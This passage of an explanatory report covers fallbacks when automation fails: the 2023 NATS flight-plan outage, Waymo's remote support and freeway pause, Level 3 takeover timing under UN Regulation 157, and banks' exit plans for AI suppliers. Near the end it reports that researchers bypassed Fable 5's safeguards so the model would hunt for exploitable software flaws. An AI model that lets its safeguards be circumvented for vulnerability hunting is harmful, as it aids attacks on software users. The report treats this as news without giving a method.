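NATS estimated that reaching 80% of the automatic system's capacity by hand would require about 200 extra staff, on call around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, and cost £10.75 million a year. It also expected more typing errors and considered the resulting safety risk unacceptable. The CAA panel agreed that manual work on this scale was not justified.

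The cost argument is less clear than the safety one. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, which would pay for the extra staff for seven to nine years, longer than the almost five years the system had run before this failure. But extra staff would not have prevented all the losses, and they would have helped with only one kind of fault. NATS also had less reason than its customers to pay for them, because it expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its targets that year, while airlines lost about £65 million.

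The panel made 34 recommendations to NATS, the CAA, the government and the industry. It asked NATS to review its contingency arrangements so that as much airspace as possible stays open for as long as possible, and it called for regular rehearsals across the industry. It also wanted the CAA to consider capacity as well as safety when choosing which new systems to audit. The CAA had concentrated on whether a fallback was safe, so a severe loss of capacity was not ordinarily a reason for an audit.

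The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (2025) records that by December 2025 NATS had created the post of Traffic Volume Manager and the industry had held its first joint exercise. The CAA's chief executive also credited NATS with preventing a repeat of the 2023 disruption during another incident on 30 July 2025. The CAA's *Final Status Update on CAP3193 Recommendations* (2026) lists all 34 recommendations as complete or built into continuing work. Its entry on contingency arrangements gives no new figure for manual capacity, so outsiders cannot tell how many flight plans an hour NATS could now enter by hand.

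### When a whole fleet asks for help

Robotaxi companies have a different problem. Their remote staff normally help with only a small share of the driving, so they can support a large fleet as long as the cars run into trouble at different times. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars ran into trouble at the same time.

The effect of simultaneous requests is easy to underestimate. Imagine 1,000 cars that each ask for help once every five hours, and ten remote workers who can each answer 30 requests an hour. The fleet sends at most 200 requests an hour and the team can answer 300, so there is capacity to spare. In a blackout, each car instead needs an answer after every 15 minutes of driving. The team still answers only 300 an hour, and each answer buys a quarter of an hour of movement:

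cars moving = 300 answers an hour × 0.25 hours = 75

The other 925 cars are stopped, waiting for a reply. If the company had kept only 80 cars on the road from the start, close to 70 would be moving and perhaps a dozen would be stopped. A company should therefore shrink its fleet before the queue forms, because the smaller fleet would provide nearly the same service with about 900 fewer cars in the way.

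Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo said that most active trips finished before the cars pulled over or returned to depots. Someone may still have to move a car after it stops automatically. According to the SFCTA, city officials and Waymo agreed at the later hearing that the company relied too much on first responders for this.

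Stopped cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, published a commentary pointing out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. One car may have to move before another can, which is difficult to arrange if remote staff treat each request separately. They would do better with a map of all the stopped cars and the authority to clear a whole junction in sequence.

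More remote staff would not help if the cars lost their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and that hundreds of stopped cars could block roads after an earthquake or flood. A reduced mode for such events has to work without a reply from anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo's response was to update its driving software to handle power cuts better. If the change works, fewer cars will need to request help.

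### Giving up the hardest part of the service

A company can also keep its whole fleet running and withdraw it from the conditions it handles worst. In November 2026, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the United States but continued on city streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Passengers could still travel, though some journeys would take longer.

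California's Department of Motor Vehicles had forced part of this decision. On 11 November it barred the cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. It also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles on another freeway. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) adds that Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets.

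Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in May 2026, and in June it recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. After it resumed the rides, cars again entered construction zones. The regulator now requires Waymo to show that its corrective action is effective before the current restriction ends. This condition is stricter than requiring Waymo to install a fix, and it is a good one for any model that has failed twice in the same way.

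### Older models, simpler models and fixed rules

In a reduced mode, software could settle routine claims while people handle the rest. The insurer might return to last year's model, use a simpler one that needs fewer details, or apply fixed rules.

An older version is useful if the latest update caused the fault. Tests in June 2024 showed that NATS's original 2018 software would have sent the troublesome flight plan to a person and continued processing the others, because it had a check that recognised the result as nonsensical. The manufacturer left out this check when it rewrote much of the software in 2021, and NATS did not know that it had existed. But NATS could not simply have kept the 2018 version as a spare, because the rewrite accommodated a change in how aircraft fly through Scottish airspace. An old model has a similar problem if the insurer has since introduced policies that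 were not in its training data.

NATS had a backup machine in a separate room, with its own power supply and data feed. These precautions protect against a broken machine, but not against a fault in the software that both machines ran. NATS told the CAA panel that developing different software for the backup would be expensive, and that it did this only for more critical systems such as radar and radio.

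The panel also thought that the system should have set aside a plan that made it fail. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were affected, and the manufacturer said that losing a message could corrupt later messages that amended it. These are reasons to send the plan to a person rather than delete it, but they don't justify giving the backup the same plan that had just stopped the main system. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this.

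Learned models can share faults in less visible ways. Two models trained on the same past decisions may repeat the same mistakes, and both will fail if they read from the same damaged database. The insurer can test for shared mistakes by running both models on old claims with known answers. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of the claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.25%. If both are wrong on the same 3%, the backup fails on 60% of the claims the main model gets wrong. That backup would be useful in an outage but a poor check on the main model's decisions. Testing on old claims also cannot reveal faults in data the models will both receive in future.

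Fixed rules are cruder, but staff can read them and predict their mistakes. Suppose the insurer automatically pays any claim under €200 that has a receipt, and 40 of the 100 claims arriving each hour qualify. Staff now receive the other 60, so after six hours 180 claims are waiting, and the backlog takes nine hours to clear. In those six hours, the insurer has automatically paid 240 claims. If it should have refused 5% of them, averaging €150 each, the mistakes cost €1,800. A manager can approve that loss in advance and cap total payments in case fraudsters discover the rule.

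The fallback rule, like staff working by hand, must be able to access claims and payments without the model, so it cannot use any fraud score the model produces.

### Returning to normal

At NATS, engineers isolated the troublesome plan before they understood why it had caused the failure. They ran a batch of test plans at 13:26, checked the results and restarted automatic processing at 14:27. A login problem contributed to the delay, because the only server then running did not hold the password database. Staff then replaced the national limits with local ones, which they removed in stages. They could do this safely without fully explaining the fault, as long as they kept the troublesome plan out and confirmed that the system processed the others correctly.

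The service took much longer to recover than the software. At 20:30, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour when about 20 would have been usual. Airlines had cancelled flights without knowing when the limits would end, and their aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. The backlog of passengers lasted for the rest of the week. NATS had ended its conference calls with airlines and airports at 15:00, before it eased any limits. The airlines and airports told the panel that this was too soon.

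The insurer could have the opposite problem, with too much work arriving at once. Staff first have to enter the 180 claims they decided by hand. At two minutes each, that takes six hours of staff time, and hospitals have similar work after a period on paper. The model can then score all 420 waiting claims in minutes. Suppose it normally refers a fifth of claims to human reviewers, who receive 20 an hour and can handle 24. Releasing the whole backlog would immediately send them another 84. Because they have capacity for only four extra claims an hour, they would need 21 hours to catch up, as in the original calculation.

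Managers who look only at the model's empty queue will think the incident is over and may send the extra staff home. It is better to release 20 old claims an hour, most urgent first. The reviewers then get exactly the 24 referrals an hour they can handle, and the backlog still clears in 21 hours.

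## Handing a car back to its driver

A driver whose car can no longer drive itself may have ten seconds to take over, whereas an insurer that loses its claims model has hours to organise a slower way of working. The driver may also be watching a film when the takeover request comes. The outcome depends on how early the car issues the request, what the driver was doing, and what the car does if nobody responds.

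### What each level of automation asks of the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive anywhere that a person could. Takeovers matter most in the middle of the scale:

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road all the time and correct the system without being asked |
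| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam | Stay able to drive, and take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if necessary | Nothing, while the system is driving |

The person in a Level 3 car is called the fallback-ready user. They may look away from the road, but they may not sleep or climb into the back seat. They must respond to takeover requests and to obvious mechanical failures.

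The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes who is responsible. Under UN rules on driver assistance (published in EUR-Lex), Level 2 systems "assist the driver but never replace the driver", so the driver remains responsible for control throughout. The system may let the driver disengage only at Level 3 and above.

When something goes wrong, a Level 3 user may have to work out what the traffic is doing without having followed it beforehand, whereas a Level 2 driver should already know and a Level 4 passenger never needs to.

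### From the request to a steady car

Imagine a car driving itself at 130 km/h towards roadworks where the lane markings disappear. A successful takeover has six steps:

1. The system detects that it is about to reach a limit.
2. It issues a takeover request, using sound, light or vibration, and keeps driving.
3. The driver looks up, puts down whatever they were holding, and returns their hands to the wheel.
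4. The driver works out which lane is closing, how fast the traffic is moving and whether another car is alongside.
5. The driver deliberately steers or brakes.
6. The driver steadies the car and gets through the roadworks.

Researchers disagree about which driver action marks the end of a takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and measured takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which is usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Some experimenters instead measure the time until the driver's hands reach the wheel. That is a poorer measure of readiness, because drivers return their hands largely by reflex and take about as long in easy situations as in hard ones, while understanding the scene takes longer in difficult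 traffic.

Even the better measure ends at the fifth step, so a takeover time of three seconds does not mean that the car is under control after three seconds.

Every later step in a handover depends on the car first issuing a takeover request. If a learned model misidentifies a stationary lorry and the system detects no problem, it issues no request. A Level 3 user need not watch the road, so probably nobody would notice the error. Takeover experiments normally begin with a request, so they cannot measure how often this would happen.

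### The rules in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a Level 3 motorway system must do for approval in the countries that apply the regulation. It covers roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h. The current version, the 01 series of amendments, took effect on 4 January 2023 and allows up to 130 km/h. *UN R157* (2022), from the vehicle rules database GlobalAutoRegs, lists four later supplements on matters such as data recording and lane changes, and describes none of them as changing the takeover timings.

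When the car must issue its request depends on the reason:

- Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must do so early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds.
- After an unexpected event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem.
- After a failure that affects its ability to meet the rules, it must do so immediately.

The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and it may slow down. It must turn off any film or game on the car's own screens and make the request more insistent within four seconds. It has no control over a driver's phone or book.

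When a driver takes hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it ends automated driving, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can override the system by steering firmly, but the force required may depend on whether they appear attentive.

If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre (an automatic stop). It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, except in a severe failure, when it may start at once. It turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². If it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, it can head for the hard shoulder or another safer place. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. The car may not move off again without manual input, and the driver has to restart it before using the system again.

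At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres each second, so a ten-second budget uses up a lot of road:

distance during the request = 36.1 × 10 = 361 metres

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 350 m |
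| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 525 m |

A car travelling at 130 km/h must therefore issue its request more than half a kilometre before a planned exit. The road may not stay clear for the full ten seconds. At that speed, the car would reach an obstacle 250 metres ahead in less than seven seconds. It has to deal with such obstacles itself, and the regulation requires it to brake hard or swerve safely if a collision is imminent, whether or not the driver has responded.

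### Checking that somebody is available

The car must also check the driver before any problem arises. It must issue a takeover request if the driver undoes the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

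In the slowest sequence the rules permit before a request, a driver who fainted would have almost a minute before the car began to stop:

| Time since the last signs of availability | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Warns the driver |
| 45 seconds | Issues a takeover request |
| 49 seconds | Makes the request more insistent |
| 55 seconds, at the earliest | Begins its automatic stop |

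At a constant 130 km/h, the car would travel almost two kilometres in that time. Manufacturers may set stricter checks, but a driver absorbed in a film can still blink and move their head, so the checks are better at detecting a sleeping driver than one who is unaware of the traffic.

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are not yet fully in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, says the new Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

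According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, the new rules separate driving features that need a fallback user from those that don't. A feature that needs one must verify that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the new regulation.

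### Carmakers withdraw their Level 3 systems

Few drivers ever had a Level 3 car, and the main manufacturers in Europe and the United States have stopped offering the feature in new versions of their models. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported in early 2026 that only Mercedes-Benz, in its S-Class and EQS, and BMW, in its 7 Series, offered Level 3 in Germany. Both have since dropped it when revising those models. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, scrapped its programme in 2025, according to Carscoops.

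| System | Conditions | Top speed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot in Germany | Motorways | 95 km/h | Absent from the revised S-Class and EQS |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot in the US | Certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight | 64 km/h (40 mph) | Absent from the revised S-Class and EQS |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | No rain, construction zones, toll plazas or temperatures below 3°C | 60 km/h | Absent from the revised 7 Series |

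TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* gives the American limits, and BMWBLOG gives BMW's. None of these systems came close to the 130 km/h that the UN rules allow. Owners of older cars may still have the feature, but InsideEVs found it unclear what would happen to American customers who already used Drive Pilot.

The companies explained their decisions mainly in commercial terms. BMW told reporters that demand was too low to make the system profitable. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes also blamed American regulation, which would have required it to certify the system state by state. American customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year for a feature that worked mostly in traffic jams. *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, now intends to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, which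 he expects in production cars after 2030. BMW is still developing Level 3, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026).

### How long drivers take

The best-known early synthesis, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, gathered 520 takeover results from 129 studies. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Most were fairly short, but a few were very long. The meta-analysis linked longer times to handheld devices and to less urgent situations. A driver holding a phone has to put it down first, and the UN rule about the car's own screens doesn't speed that up.

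The review by Liang and colleagues found no single takeover time that suits every situation. It describes an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which younger drivers took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, less than heavy traffic did, but talking on a phone is much less of an obstacle than holding one and reading from it.

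Age had no clear effect in the same experiment. But in a study by Li and colleagues, among drivers who had been reading, older ones took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. When Yoon and colleagues added vibration to a visual request, average times fell by about half a second or slightly less.

Urgency makes drivers take over faster without making them readier, which complicates comparisons of takeover times. Wu and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.07 seconds when drivers had a three-second budget and 3.47 seconds when they had eleven. The review reports that tight budgets can produce quick takeovers followed by overreactions and poor driving.

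Experiments usually give drivers seven seconds to take over. A 2013 study by Gold and colleagues helped establish this figure, but it also found that drivers had a poor grasp of the situation in that time. Across the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, researchers recommended from 5 to 15 seconds.

### How much time to add

Drivers need time after their first input to finish the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the budget in two:

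time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

In ten of the experiments, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended time budget left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds beyond that. This suggests a budget of a little under nine seconds.

That figure is probably too low to be a safe minimum. In eight of the ten experiments, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried, or an even longer one. They showed that the shorter budgets were worse, but not that the longest one was long enough.

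Liang and colleagues also warn against very long budgets, because a driver who sees no problem after an early request may take it for a false alarm. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged ten seconds acceptable, while older drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. From such findings, the review proposes a qualitative curve on which results improve as the budget grows and then get worse, but it doesn't measure where the peak lies.

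Its preferred solution is an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need to take over in this situation and adds a buffer. In her doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) develops the idea with driving-simulator experiments. She builds a model that predicts takeover times, studies how drivers' characteristics and spare mental capacity affect them, and compares ways of allocating the buffer. She concludes that adaptive budgets can make takeovers more reliable.

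The thesis covers planned, low-urgency takeovers, such as those before roadworks that the car knows about in advance. Liang excludes sudden events, such as a car ahead braking hard, because they leave too little time and need an automatic response. A lower speed gives the driver more time, which prediction cannot do. A car that detects roadworks 361 metres ahead gives its driver ten seconds at 130 km/h and 16 seconds at 80 km/h.

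### Why an average is a poor target

Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Most drivers then take around the typical time, and a few take far longer. Let the median be 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms 0.6. These values are for illustration, though they produce the kind of long tail that Zhang and colleagues found. The share of drivers who need more than ten seconds is:

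P(time > 10) = 1 − Φ(ln(10 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.6) = 1 − Φ(2.01) ≈ 0.02

Here Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. About 2% of drivers would not have acted within the ten seconds. A designer who set the time budget at the average takeover time, 3.6 seconds in this example, would leave 38% of drivers too little time to act.

The picture gets worse once the buffer is included. The review cites an experiment in which drivers needed at least four seconds after their first input to keep collisions below a chosen rate. Applying that figure to the same distribution gives:

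| Time budget | Drivers who have not acted in time | Drivers left with less than four seconds, including those who have not acted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 8% | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 2% | 12% |
| 12 seconds | 1% | 5% |
| 15 seconds | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Ten seconds would give 98% of drivers enough time to respond, but only 88% enough time to respond and steer. If the standard deviation were 0.7 instead of 0.6, with the same median, about 4% of drivers would miss the ten-second limit instead of 2%.

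Under Regulation 157, the car can stop itself if the driver misses the limit, so a late response does not necessarily cause a crash. In this example, if the car began stopping at exactly ten seconds, every 1,000 requests would lead to about 22 automatic stops. Some would end in a motorway lane, where other drivers would have to avoid the stopped car.

### Driving well after taking over

A driver who responds quickly can still make a mistake, such as grabbing the wheel and steering into the next lane. The system switches off once the driver takes control, so it can no longer stop the car automatically, as it could if the driver had ignored the request. The UN regulation reduces this risk by requiring the attention check and by keeping separate safety systems, such as emergency braking and stability control, switched on. It also permits a steering aid that fades as the driver gets used to the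 wheel again.

Researchers have not agreed on how to score the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators, including steering movements, distance from the lane centre, braking and the driver's own sense of comfort. The choice of indicator can reverse a study's conclusion. Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. Abrupt braking could also surprise the driver behind. Studies that report only response time do not measure takeover quality.

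Most of the evidence comes from simulators. Participants know that somebody is observing them and can guess that the automation will hand over before the session ends. An owner who has watched films through months of uneventful traffic jams has much less reason to expect a request to take over. Simulators are still the only safe place to test what happens when a driver responds too late.

The available road data is little help in estimating how quickly an ordinary owner reading a book would take over. Favarò and colleagues studied 1,143 takeovers in prototype cars on Californian roads. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from that study, less than half the average in the 2019 meta-analysis, and cite the difference as a warning about applying simulator results to real cars. But the drivers were test drivers, whose job was to supervise the automation, so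 the comparison mixes the effect of a real road with the effect of being at work and paying attention.

### Does Level 3 ask too much?

The case against Level 3 is that it lets drivers stop paying attention but still relies on them to take over at short notice. According to Endsley's automation conundrum, this problem gets worse as the system improves. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem, and that low demand was only part of the reason it withdrew from Level 3.

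Manufacturers reply that the arrangement makes driving safer. BMW Group advertised its system as improving comfort and safety, and as working reliably in the dark. The system's narrow operating conditions support part of this claim, because in slow traffic the car covers less ground while the driver looks up, and an automatic stop is less likely to surprise anyone. But success in traffic jams would be weak evidence that a system is safe at 130 km/h.

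Regulators have responded by making the car less dependent on the driver. It must handle imminent collisions itself, monitor whether the driver is available, and stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. These rules deal well with the objection that some people will not respond in ten seconds, but less well with the objections that people may respond badly or that the system may not recognise its own mistake. As the automatic stop improves, the car comes closer to Level 4 and there is less reason to rely on a fallback user.

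Governments also disagreed about the speed limit. Germany proposed raising it from 60 to 130 km/h in 2020, with broad support from countries including France, China and the UK, according to meeting reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs. The same reports show that Switzerland opposed the increase and that experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it. The recorded objections were about the order in which to write the rules, not whether drivers could take over at the higher speed. The forum adopted the increase in 2022.

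The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that users should not be responsible while the system is driving, and that their role should be clear and consistent between countries. This would protect a driver from blame for an error made before the request to take over, but it doesn't settle who is at fault three seconds after the request, when the driver has touched the wheel but does not yet understand the scene.

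The commercial withdrawals don't show whether people can take over when asked. A feature that costs thousands of euros and works only in dry traffic jams could sell poorly even if every driver took over perfectly. The replacements also still need a human fallback. Mercedes is moving customers to a more capable Level 2 system that can drive through city streets while the driver keeps their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. That driver is supposed to notice errors without a takeover request, so they have no guaranteed amount of time to respond.

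In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects to new UN rules for assisted driving. The rules allow a car to overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, and allow hands-off driving on motorways as long as the car checks that the driver is looking ahead. This check cannot establish that the driver would notice a mistake, because people are bad at monitoring a system that rarely fails. A driver reading a book takes longer to understand what is happening on the road, but at least the driver and the car's designers both know that the driver isn't watching it.

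### Whether drivers lose their skill

Takeover experiments mostly involve people who still do nearly all their own driving. After years of automated driving, the same people might put their hands back on the wheel just as quickly but then drive worse. There is little direct evidence on this. The experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulated vary the traffic, the distraction and the time budget, but they do not track drivers' unaided skill over years of automated driving.

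Level 3 cars are unlikely to show soon whether drivers lose skill when the car drives for them. BMW's system was on sale for about two years and worked only at low speed in good weather, so owners still had to do their fast, winter and town driving themselves.

Systems that can be used in more situations could reduce driving skill more. Suppose someone drives 300 hours a year. If a traffic-jam system takes over 30 of them, the driver keeps 270 hours of practice and loses mainly the easiest kind. If a door-to-door Level 2 system handles 240 hours, only 60 remain. The driver still has to watch the road during those 240 hours, which may preserve some knowledge of how traffic behaves. But monitoring did not preserve the manual skill of Bainbridge's process operators, and drivers could plausibly lose theirs too, because steering and braking also require continuous physical control.

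To test this, researchers would have to measure the same people's driving with the automation off, before they start using it and again a year or more later, and compare them with a similar group who continue to drive by hand. The test would have to include a wet bend or a sudden obstacle, because the loss might not show in ordinary cruising. People who learn to drive in highly automated cars would need a separate study, since they may never have had the skill that older drivers could lose.

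## Planning for the loss of an AI supplier in banking

Regulators in the EU and the UK require banks to plan for losing a technology supplier. The exit plan sets out how the bank would move a service away from the supplier without unacceptable disruption. A bank may never get its supplier back, and its staff may have to do the work for weeks while colleagues put a replacement in place. Air traffic controllers and taxi companies that lose their automation usually get it back within a day or so.

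### What EU law requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU. It regulates their use of information and communication technology (ICT) services, a category broad enough to include a learned model that a bank uses over the internet.

DORA is strictest about critical or important functions, those whose disruption would seriously damage a firm's finances, its ability to keep operating or its compliance with the law. If an outside ICT service supports such a function, Article 28 requires the firm to have an exit strategy. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking regulations or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan sufficiently.

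Under Article 30 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the contract must require the supplier to return the firm's data in an accessible format if the supplier closes or the contract ends, and to keep providing the service for a transition period while the firm moves to a replacement. Article 11 requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year. Another EU standard, which the compliance vendor Orbiq summarises in *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), requires a separate documented plan for each contract, with realistic scenarios and a schedule that fits the contract's exit terms.

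DORA also required the EU's supervisors to draft more detailed rules on continuity testing. The rules had to account for the insolvency of a supplier and, where relevant, political risks in the supplier's country. The resulting standards are part of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024).

### What the UK regulator expects

The PRA's *SS2/21*, which sets out what the regulator expects when firms outsource, concentrates on stressed exits. A firm makes a stressed exit when a supplier becomes insolvent or fails so badly that ordinary continuity measures are not enough. The PRA calls this a last resort and does not prescribe how to do it. It is concerned with whether the firm can continue its important services within their impact tolerances.

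Planning should start before the firm signs the contract, while it is comparing suppliers and can identify possible backups. The firm should estimate the cost, time and staff an exit would take, and choose indicators that would trigger one. It should test its plans for stressed exits "as far as possible", a looser standard than DORA's requirement for sufficient testing.

The PRA also lists good practices from its 2019 review of insurers that had outsourced the administration of their policies. Some insurers had asked whether they would need more staff to bring the work back in-house, and where the staff would sit. Some had contracts that would transfer the supplier's employees to the insurer. Such a contract is a sensible precaution when the supplier employs hundreds of people who know the work, but it doesn't help a bank that rents a model, because the model's developer employs nobody who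 sorts the bank's fraud alerts.

### Critical suppliers and the missing AI developers

The EU and the UK also supervise some suppliers directly, because a failure at one supplier could affect many financial firms at once. Neither had placed a specialist AI developer under this supervision by early December 2026.

The EU published its first list of 19 critical providers on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says the authorities began with financial firms' registers of their technology contracts. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list covers cloud companies, data centres, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology. It includes Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, which is part of a large AI developer, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

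Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that the extension could eventually happen.

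In the UK, the Treasury chooses the critical suppliers, usually on the financial regulators' recommendation, though it can act without one, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The first four came under supervision on 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The July list met the cloud part of that recommendation.

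Designating a supplier as critical makes it answerable for its resilience but does not give banks a substitute. The EU's overseers can demand information, inspect a supplier, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose penalties. Banks must still plan for disruption themselves, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* makes the same point about British firms.

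### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or a more powerful model, Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

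AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards so that the model would look for exploitable flaws in software. Anthropic objected that the flaws in the demonstration it saw were minor and that other public models could find them too. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the order as the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model.

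A contractual transition period would have been useless to a European bank in this case, because Anthropic could not lawfully have continued to serve it. Designation under DORA would not have helped much either, because European supervisors can inspect a supplier's continuity plans but cannot overrule the US government.

Access returned in stages. Tech Policy Press reported that the Commerce Department first allowed Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organisations that the government had approved. A bank in Frankfurt that had planned to wait out the interruption would still have had no access to Mythos 5.

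Banks could not count on switching to a rival's newest model. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. The two companies run separate services, but the same government could restrict both. A bank that listed its shared risks by looking only at data centres and networks would have missed this one.

There is much less evidence about how business users coped. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could go back to an older one. The two withdrawn models had also been on sale for only a few days, too short for a careful bank to have tested one and come to depend on it. The episode is strong evidence of how suddenly a bank can lose a supplier, but it provides little evidence about whether the bank could manage without one.

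Most of the advice after the shutdown was about preparing for another one. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, called it a warning for companies that use AI to serve customers. The research firm Forrester, in *Total Recall*, pointed to the risk posed by who can switch a model off and with how little warning, which is separate from what the model can do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their AI users. For an international bank, that could mean finding out which of its analysts would lose access under a similar order.

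An industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). In the autumn, those customers still had little information to plan with. Conner pointed out that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing advanced models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

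### Retirements, outages and attacks

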